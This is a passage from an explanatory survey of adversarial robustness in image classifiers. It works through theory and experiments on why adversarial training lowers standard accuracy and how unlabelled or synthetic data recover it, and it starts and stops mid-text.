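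Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. When they restricted standard training to the most strongly correlated pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations then raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

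### Looking for such features in photographs

In a photograph, useful patterns do not come as separate numbers, so researchers need another way to find them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They measure how useful it is before and after the worst permitted alteration:

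$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A feature is useful and non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive without an attack and negative under one. In the example with 10,000 weak features, their scaled average has a usefulness of 0.95, and the strong feature has 0.90. An attack with ε = 0.06 lowers the average's usefulness to −0.95 but the strong feature's only to 0.84. Standard training therefore slightly favours the average, which an attacker can completely reverse.

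Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild every training image so that it kept only what that network responded to. To rebuild a picture of a cat, for example, they started from a randomly chosen training image and altered it step by step until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as for the cat. They labelled the result "cat". Patterns left over from the starting image were useless for learning, since that image could have come from any class. The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one.

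The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images, with attacks under two ℓ2 limits:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

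The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it classified nearly half of the test images correctly when attacked under the smaller limit. This accuracy held even when the attack ran for as many as 2,500 steps. The choice of data can therefore make a model more robust without any change in the training method, although this network was still much less robust than one with adversarial training.

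### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a new class, then altered the image slightly so that a standard network predicted that class. A picture of a cat, for example, still looked like a cat but was now labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

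They first chose each image's new class at random. In a second version, they used the next class on the list, so all cats were labelled as deer. The second version is the stricter test because it always pairs what a person can see in the images with the same wrong class. A network that learned this pairing perfectly would get every ordinary test image wrong.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
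|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, so even in the stricter test the network learned a great deal from alterations that people can barely see.

This also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If both have learned the same faint patterns, reversing those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the data with shifted labels, then trained five network designs on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this data.

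Tsipras and colleagues attacked standard and robust networks with much larger changes to the pictures than adversarial training had allowed for. The altered pictures looked like noisy versions of the originals when the target was a standard network, but often looked like pictures of another class when it was a robust one. This suggests that robust networks rely more on patterns that people also use.

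### Objections to the experiments

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and reports no failed attempts to reproduce the results. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each wrote his own version of the mislabelling experiment and got the same effect.

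Goh's objection was that the alterations might also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An alteration of 0.1 can't reverse the feature, but can move it slightly towards the new label. When the labels are random, this small shift is the only connection between the feature and the label, so a network might learn from it. Goh found that such traces explain a small part of the random-label result, but found no evidence that they affect the shifted-label result. With shifted labels, the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, so a network that relied on them would learn the wrong rule. The shifted-label result (43.7%) is therefore better evidence than the random-label result (63.3%).

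Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary images by training on another model's mistakes, without any adversarial changes to the images. The new network may therefore simply have been copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that it copies features, but argue that this works only if those features are useful on real images. Their reply is convincing on this point, since a network that had copied only useless features would do badly on the test set.

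Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. He also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no non-robust features, for instance when a network has fitted wrong labels. Ilyas's group replied that they had never meant to deny this. They claimed only that fixing such faults will not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from patterns that do predict the label.

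The experiments provide less evidence about the accuracy gap. They show that non-robust features are useful, but a network that stops using them might get the same information from robust features. In the first experiment, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by only 4.4 points, so most test images must contain enough robust evidence to classify them. The loss may come from the few images that don't, but poor training or too little data could also have caused it.

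### Using a fragile feature less

A robust model does not have to ignore a fragile feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a task in which both classes follow normal distributions, and the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Robust training leaves the means alone but makes the model treat every feature as noisier than it is. It replaces the true covariance matrix Σ, which describes the noise, with

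$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ gets smaller as the attacker's ε grows. The result applies to small ε and a slightly simplified version of the problem.

Suppose one feature has means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and a second, independent feature has means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature's variance is so small that it is the better predictor, but an ℓ2 change of 0.2 can move its mean to zero. Standard training gives the features weights of 1 and 20. Robust training with λ = 10, a value chosen for illustration, treats the variances as about 1.19 and 0.137, which reduces the weights to 0.84 and 1.46.

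| | Standard weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit of 0.2 | 67.2% | 82.4% |

The robust classifier still uses the second feature, but much less. Real networks may do something similar, which would explain why their standard accuracy falls gradually as ε rises.

### Is the conflict in the data or in the classifier?

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for an artificial task, and applying it to photographs takes a further assumption. In the 2019 conference version of the paper, they wrote that an inherent tension between robustness and accuracy exists, but in the last revised version they wrote only that it "may exist".

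Human vision is the usual counterexample. People still recognise photographs when each pixel value is changed by 8/255, so the pictures must contain robust evidence of their class. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with reasonable accuracy, but not that a robust model could be as accurate as the best standard model.

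A dataset can contain non-robust features even when robustness requires no loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task that contains such features but also allows a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. On this task, standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and adversarial training finds the perfect one.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumes that robust and accurate image classifiers exist, because people seem to classify images this way. On this view, robustness and accuracy conflict because current models are too simple to represent such a classifier, however well they are trained and however much data or computing time they get.

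Nakkiran's first example uses inputs made up of many numbers, each of which equals the class, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and is its opposite otherwise. With 22,500 such numbers, their sum has a mean of 450 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign is right about 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change each number by half can shift the sum by 11,250, which is far more than enough to reverse it. Every linear classifier is vulnerable on this task. Among those that simply add up some of the numbers, Nakkiran proves that

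$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1$$

where γ is a constant that does not depend on how many numbers there are. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

Yet a slightly more complex classifier avoids the conflict by rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding. This undoes the attack and brings robust accuracy back to 99.87%. Rounding works because an altered value such as 0.5 never occurs in the original data. It would not help on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the altered weak features look normal for the other class.

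Robustness can also require far more computation than rounding. In Nakkiran's second example, one number in the input encodes the label in a faint signal, and the only other way to get the label is a hard calculation on the rest of the input. A standard classifier reads the signal. If an attacker erases it, the classifier has to do the calculation, which takes time exponential in the length of the input. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, but it would take too long to run on long inputs.

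Nakkiran's explanation fits the ImageNet results of Salman and colleagues, in which larger networks lost less standard accuracy. But larger networks may also be easier to train or learn more from the same images, so these results do not show that simplicity causes the loss.

### How far robustness moves the boundary

A recent theorem goes further in Nakkiran's direction by placing no restriction on the classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study tasks with two classes. They compare the classifier with the highest possible standard accuracy, called the Bayes classifier, with the one that has the highest possible robust accuracy at a given ε. Within any bounded region, they prove a limit on how far apart the two can be:

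$$\text{distance}\;\le\;\begin{cases}C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth}\\ C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if it has corners}\end{cases}$$

The distance between two classifiers is the furthest that any point one assigns to a given class lies from the set of points the other assigns to that class. C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the data and the number of input values. The theorem holds for any of the usual measures of alteration, including per-value limits, but the exact meaning of "smooth" depends on the measure.

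An attacker can push any input within ε of the decision boundary across it. A shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs exposed, so robust training tends to shorten it by rounding off corners. Rounding a corner to radius r reduces robust error in proportion to εr but adds ordinary errors in proportion to r³, so the two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε.

The theorem also requires that every input be possible and that the two class densities be continuous. A class density describes how common each input is in that class. Near the boundary, the difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. It is hard to check whether photographs meet these conditions.

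### Do the two theorems contradict each other?

Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. That is true of the theorem on support vector machines, but the 19% limit applies to every classifier, including more flexible models.

The theorem of Morris and colleagues does not apply here because the strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density. This difference does not matter, because adding a little random noise to the feature would give it one. The 19% limit would still hold, since no value of the noisy feature could favour one class by more than 19 to 1.

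Morris and colleagues limit a distance, which they call geometric accuracy, not the share of correct answers. In the example with 10,000 weak features, more than 99% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the Bayes boundary, measured by the largest change to any one number. A robust boundary could be within ε of the Bayes boundary, as their theorem requires, and still give a different answer on nearly every input.

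The theorems also concern different sizes of ε. Morris and colleagues describe what happens as ε shrinks while the data stay the same. The limit from Tsipras and colleagues applies only when ε is at least 2η, which is 0.06 in the example. At ε = 0.01, averaging the weak features still gives 99.87% standard accuracy and 97.72% robust accuracy, so there is little conflict between the two.

For photographs, the new theorem's usefulness therefore depends on whether 8/255 counts as small, which its constants make hard to determine. With a smooth boundary, C₁ is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10) multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the data. Since 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, the limit on the distance is about 96 times that factor. Two images can differ by at most 1 at any pixel value, so the limit is informative for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only if the factor is below about 0.01.

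Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the smaller of their two requirements has over 6,900 digits, ignoring constants.

The theorem does suggest a test, because for small ε distance can be converted into lost accuracy. If the boundary moves by a distance t, only answers in a strip of width t change. The two classes are almost equally likely inside that strip, so each changed answer lowers standard accuracy only slightly on average, and the loss is roughly proportional to t². For a smooth boundary, the loss should therefore be at most proportional to ε². This matches the rule of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, which the CIFAR-10 measurements did not follow.

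One possible reason is that the values of ε in those measurements are too large for the theory to apply, in which case some of the loss may be unavoidable. The other is that the trained networks fall well short of the best robust classifier, in which case better training or more data could recover part of the loss.

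## Why accuracy falls: too little data and the way models generalise

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained had 100% accuracy on its training images, both standard and robust, but did much worse on new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that the network was flexible enough and that the problem is generalisation, meaning how well a model does on inputs it has not seen. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because large networks can also memorise images with random labels. Fitting 50,000 training images therefore does not prove that a network could represent a rule that is robust everywhere.

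### Robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a learner needs for a simple classification task. Each input consists of d numbers. One class is centred on an unknown vector θ* and the other on −θ*, and every number has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The vector θ* has length √d, as it would if every entry were 1 or −1, and σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d.

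The learner reverses the signs of the inputs from the second class, averages all the training inputs, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A single training example is then enough for a standard error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1% under a per-value limit ε, with ε no larger than ¼, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d (or just one, if ε is tiny). Cleverer methods cannot do much better. For any learning algorithm, with c a constant and θ* drawn at random from a normal distribution,

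$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{expected robust error}\ge\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big)$$

A learner with so few examples therefore does hardly better under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Suppose, for example, that d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5. The averaging classifier then gives roughly these results:

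| Training examples | Summed sizes of the weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,500 | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 25,300 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 9 | 17,900 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 16 | 14,500 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, the typical error in each weight is six times the weight's correct value. On an ordinary input, the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel, and the average score for the right class is still about 10,000. But an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and errors in either direction increase that sum. The attack lowers the score by about 24,300 after one training example and 7,300 after 16.

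The lower limit for all algorithms has a different proof, based on an attacker who has seen the training data. The attacker calculates the best possible estimate of θ*, subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. This attack is permitted if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, which is likely when examples are few and noisy, because the best estimate then stays close to zero. The same alteration works against every learner trained on those data, which offers another reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

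If d is 16 times as large and σ grows with it, robustness requires about four times as many examples, while one example is still enough for standard accuracy. The theorem can't be used to calculate how many images are needed for CIFAR-10, because it assumes that the data come from two normal distributions with different centres, and photographs are not distributed that way.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on the form of the data. In a second task, Schmidt and colleagues use inputs whose numbers are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each altered number back to 1 or −1 needs only one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed layer that does similar rounding greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. On CIFAR-10, such a layer made no significant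 difference.

They also trained networks on random portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographed house numbers. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the number of training images grew.

This helps explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images. It doesn't explain why standard accuracy falls, because in the table above standard accuracy is high from the first example and never gets worse.

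### How a correct example can make a model worse

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even though it gives the model extra examples with correct labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses a small linear model to show how. The model predicts a number by multiplying each of three input numbers by a weight and adding the results. The following example uses the paper's set-up with invented figures.

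Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 5), with no noise. The only training example has input (0, 0, 1) and output 5, which fixes the third weight at 5 but provides no information about the other two. Among the weights that fit, the trainer chooses those with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 5).

Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 2. The first two weights must add up to 2, and the smallest such weights are 1 and 1. The standard error is the average squared error on new inputs. With independent inputs that average zero, it is the squared error in each weight multiplied by the variance of the matching input, then summed:

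| | Weights | Standard error, x₁ and x₂ equally variable | Standard error, x₂ with ten times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | (2, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| One example | (0, 0, 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Two examples | (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 11 |

The true rule fits both the original example and the extra one perfectly, but adding the extra one still raises the standard error from 4 to 11 when the second input varies most. This happens because the trainer splits the output of 2 evenly between two inputs, although only the first contributes to it. The split improves the first weight but introduces an error in the second, which was already right. An altered version of the original input, such as (1, 1, 0.6), would have the same effect. Its correct output is also 5, so standard error can rise even if an alteration never changes the right answer.

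The general formula for the improvement is

$$\text{error before}-\text{error after}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the extra examples reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. In the example, v is (1, 1, 0) and w is (1, −1, 0). The first term, which is never negative, is 11. The second is −18, so the improvement is −7.

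Extra examples can't raise the standard error in three cases: when all inputs are independent and equally variable, when a single extra example points along one of the natural axes of the data (an eigenvector of Σ), or when there is enough data for the examples together to determine every weight. With less data, the result depends on how the trainer chooses among the rules that fit.

### The gap and the size of the training set

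In an earlier example from Raghunathan and colleagues, such a loss in accuracy can disappear as the training set grows. The true rule rounds its input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are already whole numbers, and an attacker can shift them slightly in either direction without changing the right answer.

With few examples, standard training finds a straight line, which passes through all the whole-number points and so has a low error. Adversarial training must make the graph flat around each training point, so it produces a staircase with steps only where there are examples, and it does badly in between. Once the training set includes every whole number, adversarial training finds the true staircase and has a lower error than standard training. The loss in this problem is convex (it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck), so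 faulty optimisation can't explain these results.

If the true rule is a flat line instead, the robust rule is also the simplest, and adversarial training helps for every size of training set. Adversarial training thus does the most harm when robustness requires a more complicated rule than the training examples can determine.

Raghunathan and colleagues then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in standard accuracy between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the number of images increased, as it had on the staircase. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reports the same trend and suggests that the gap would vanish with unlimited data. That extrapolates a long way from at most 50,000 images. The gap was still narrowing at that size, but it could level off at two or three points instead of approaching zero.

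### Are the classes far enough apart?

The gap can close completely only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of one by examining the distances between pictures of different classes. If every picture of a cat is more than 2ε from every picture of a dog, no image lies within ε of both, so permitted alterations cannot turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image.

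They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched each dataset for the closest pair from different classes:

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
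| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are greater than 2ε, except for a handful of faulty images. SVHN, for example, contains one image twice with different labels and another that is mostly noise. The figure of 0.094 excludes these three images.

Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists for alterations of up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An altered picture of a cat is at most r from its original and at least r from every dog. The proof uses the smoothness of the classifier's scores, which change only gradually as the input changes. They conclude that the conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from current training methods. Of the methods they tested, the most robust also produced the smoothest networks, but these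 had large gaps between training and test accuracy.

However, the proof depends on the distance between all possible cats and all possible dogs, and the table covers only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that any closer pairs that exist are at least too rare to appear in the test sets.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because random points with many coordinates are nearly always far apart. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the artificial task with 10,000 weak features. Yet in a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, the closest pair from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one coordinate. With ε = 0.06, this is over 30 times 2ε, so the task would pass the distance test more easily than CIFAR-10 does. The test measures distances between collected inputs, but an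 attacker only needs to produce an input that could equally well have come from the other class, whether or not anyone has collected it.

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) calls this "no free robustness". In its construction, the sign of one input number always matches the label, so a linear classifier easily learns to reach 100% accuracy. The other input numbers, which each take one of two values, also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. If an attacker can reverse the sign of the first number, the learner has to use the arbitrary rule instead. Knowing the label for one combination of values then gives no information about the others, and 30 such numbers have over a billion combinations. Photographs are surely more regular than this, but although human vision proves that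 a robust classifier exists, it doesn't prove that 50,000 pictures are enough to learn one.

### When adversarial training raises standard accuracy

Adversarial training can also act as a regulariser, a technique that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised standard accuracy when there were few training images. The gain was clearest on MNIST and smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and it turned into a loss as they added images.

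This is hard to reconcile with the results of Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 most when there were few training images. The two groups also disagree about MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training helped at every training-set size and that standard and adversarial training ended at the same small error. They attribute the disagreement to how they set the network's starting parameters. If they are right, some of the reported loss in accuracy came from poor optimisation. The effect of more data on the gap evidently depends on details of the training as well as on the task.

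The small improvement that Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 was also on MNIST, an easy dataset. For years there was no comparable gain on ImageNet, until Xie, Tan and colleagues achieved one with a method called AdvProp (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019). They suspected that altered and unaltered images interfere with each other in batch normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. The two kinds of image have different means and variances, so those of a mixed batch suit neither.

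AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, while all other parameters are shared. The attack runs through the second set, and the network then trains on both losses together. The finished model keeps only the layers for unaltered images. The table gives standard accuracy on ImageNet for two networks of the EfficientNet family, a medium-sized one (B3) and a large one (B7):

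| Training | B3 | B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Altered images only | 78.2% | |
| Altered images first, then unaltered | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| AdvProp | | 85.2% |

The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. An even larger network, B8, reached 85.5%, a record at the time for training without extra data. Larger networks overfit more easily, so one would expect a regulariser to produce this pattern. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method on a ResNet-50 and found a gain of 0.8 points over standard training.

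AdvProp's gain in standard accuracy suggests that part of the ordinary loss comes from mixing clean and adversarial inputs in one set of statistics, a fault that better engineering can fix. But AdvProp does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy rather than build a defence, and they trained with perturbations of at most 4/255. They found higher accuracy on corrupted and unusual pictures, but the gain in standard accuracy is no evidence that a model can resist PGD without losing accuracy.

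### Losses that survive unlimited data

In other tasks, no amount of data removes the loss. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study a linear model that predicts a number. The correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, with true weights θ₀, and the attacker may move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Let S be the average squared error on unaltered inputs. For a model with weights θ, the average squared error under attack is

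$$S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\sqrt{S}$$

The attacker can increase the size of every error by ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights limit this increase. The true weights, θ₀, minimise S but are not the best weights under attack. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromise is always a shrunken copy of θ₀.

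For example, if θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and ε = 0.5, the true weights give an error of 1.00 on unaltered inputs and 2.05 under attack. Multiplying the weights by about 0.52 gives the lowest possible error under attack, 1.76, but raises the ordinary error to 1.23. The calculation assumes that the trainer knows θ₀ exactly, so more data can't help.

With limited data, the effect of adversarial training on ordinary error depends on the number of examples per parameter. When there are fewer examples than parameters, training with a small or moderate ε lowers the ordinary error, because it shrinks the weights and the noise in them. With ten examples per parameter, this benefit is almost gone, and the ordinary error starts to rise at a much smaller ε. Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern in neural networks. As the number of examples per parameter grows without limit, adversarial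 training approaches the best possible compromise between ordinary and adversarial error, but the ordinary error is still higher than it would be with standard training.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a similar result for a simplified form of the transformer, the network design behind language models. The model trains on many tasks, each with two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means. It must then classify an altered item from a new task using labelled examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given enough layers, tasks and examples, adversarial training reduces the model's robust error to the lowest level any classifier could achieve. Its standard accuracy remains below that of a model with standard training, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

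The reason is visible in the best classifiers for such a task. If μ is the mean of one class and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, their weights are

$$\text{standard: }\;\Sigma^{-1}\mu\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\;(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the attacker's limit. In the earlier task with two features of very different variance, τ is about 0.094 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.2. The best robust classifier has 82.5% robust and 91.8% standard accuracy, compared with 98.7% standard accuracy for the best standard classifier. A trainer who knows everything about this task must still give up seven points of standard accuracy to get the highest robust accuracy.

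If both features had the same variance, the two formulas would give weights in the same proportions, and there would be no conflict. More generally, Kumano finds that standard training also produces the best robust classifier if the noise is equally strong in every direction that distinguishes the classes, but not otherwise. The first theorem of Schmidt and colleagues assumes equal noise throughout. In the worked example with 10,000 numbers, the best standard classifier is therefore also the best robust one, and the only problem is a shortage of examples.

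Kumano also tested six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs, and they too lost standard accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but results varied by nearly four points between runs, so that drop could be due to chance. These training sets were finite, so the losses may come from too little data or from the way the models generalise.

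### Which assumptions decide

The theories disagree mainly about whether a permitted alteration to an input can change the answer of the best standard predictor, the one a trainer with unlimited data and computing power would find. If it can't, that predictor is already as robust as it is accurate, and any loss of accuracy comes from limited data, a model that is too simple, or imperfect training. If it can, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

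| Account | Can an alteration change the best standard answer? | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase and three-weight examples | No | None |
| Yang and colleagues, classes more than 2ε apart | No | None |
| Javanmard and colleagues | Yes, since any shift along θ₀ changes the prediction | Some |
| Kumano, unequal noise | Yes, for inputs near the boundary | Some |
| Tsipras and colleagues, weak features | Yes, for nearly all inputs | Some |

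Raghunathan and colleagues assume that small per-pixel changes do not alter the best standard predictor's answer. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has that predictor. Human vision is not a reliable test for photographs either, since the predictor may use faint patterns that people ignore.

Both causes can reduce accuracy at once. A few blurred or ambiguous pictures might cause a small permanent loss, with the rest coming from having only 50,000 training images. Mądry's network generalised badly, with robust accuracy falling from 100% on training images to 45.8% on test images, so at least part of its 7.9-point loss of standard accuracy was probably avoidable. The distance measurements and the CIFAR-10 trend are compatible with a permanent loss of zero or of a few points.

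## Recovering standard accuracy: data, model size, objectives and combined models

If a shortage of data causes much of the accuracy gap, more data should close part of it. Labelled images are expensive, but adversarial training can also use unlabelled or generated images. In published tests, this extra data has usually helped more than a new training objective, so it is the best option to try first.

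### Unlabelled images

Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, first trains a model in the standard way on the labelled images and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones. It then adversarially trains a new model on both sets, treating the guesses as correct. Some guesses are wrong, but the new model still trains on far more varied images than the labelled set alone provides.

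The experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* used CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself comes from. At ε = 8/255 and against a 20-step PGD attack, a WideResNet-28-10 reached these accuracies:

| Training | Standard, labelled only | Robust, labelled only | Standard, with unlabelled | Robust, with unlabelled |
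|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training raised the PGD model's standard accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. The unlabelled images also helped the model with standard training. The gap in standard accuracy between the adversarially trained model and a standard model with the same data narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, so more than half of each gap remained.

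AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies than this PGD attack did. The unlabelled images also matched the task unusually well, and few people training a model have half a million unlabelled images from the same source as their labelled ones.

The model needs an ordinary loss on the unlabelled images as well as a robust one. A variant that only required the output to stay the same under attack reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than without the unlabelled images.

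The earlier example with true weights of (2, 0, 5) shows why self-training can help. One extra correct example changed the learned weights from (0, 0, 5) to (1, 1, 5) and raised the standard error, because the trainer could not know that the second input had ten times the variance of the first. Unlabelled inputs provide exactly this information. In its linear form, self-training chooses the weights that minimise

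$$(\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)$$

among those that fit the labelled examples and give every permitted alteration the same output. Here θ_std stands for the weights from standard training and Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, the first two weights must still add up to 2, but the trainer now minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂². This gives about (1.82, 0.18, 5) and a standard error of 0.36, compared with 4 before the extra example and 11 after it.

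For linear models with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data, the same paper proves that self-training never has a higher standard error than standard training, and that its robust error equals its standard error. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and a gap of 4.6 points remains on CIFAR-10.

Self-training can also help when adversarial training does not lower standard accuracy. When the permitted alterations were rotations of up to 30° and small shifts, adversarial training raised a smaller network's standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and its robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Self-training raised these further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

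### Synthetic images

A trainer who lacks suitable unlabelled images can generate them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data*, and other groups have since trained on up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used better generators in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

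Bartoldson and colleagues then used far more synthetic images. The table compares three of their models with a WideResNet-28-10 that *Robust Alignment* trained with PGD on the original images alone. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack at 8/255.

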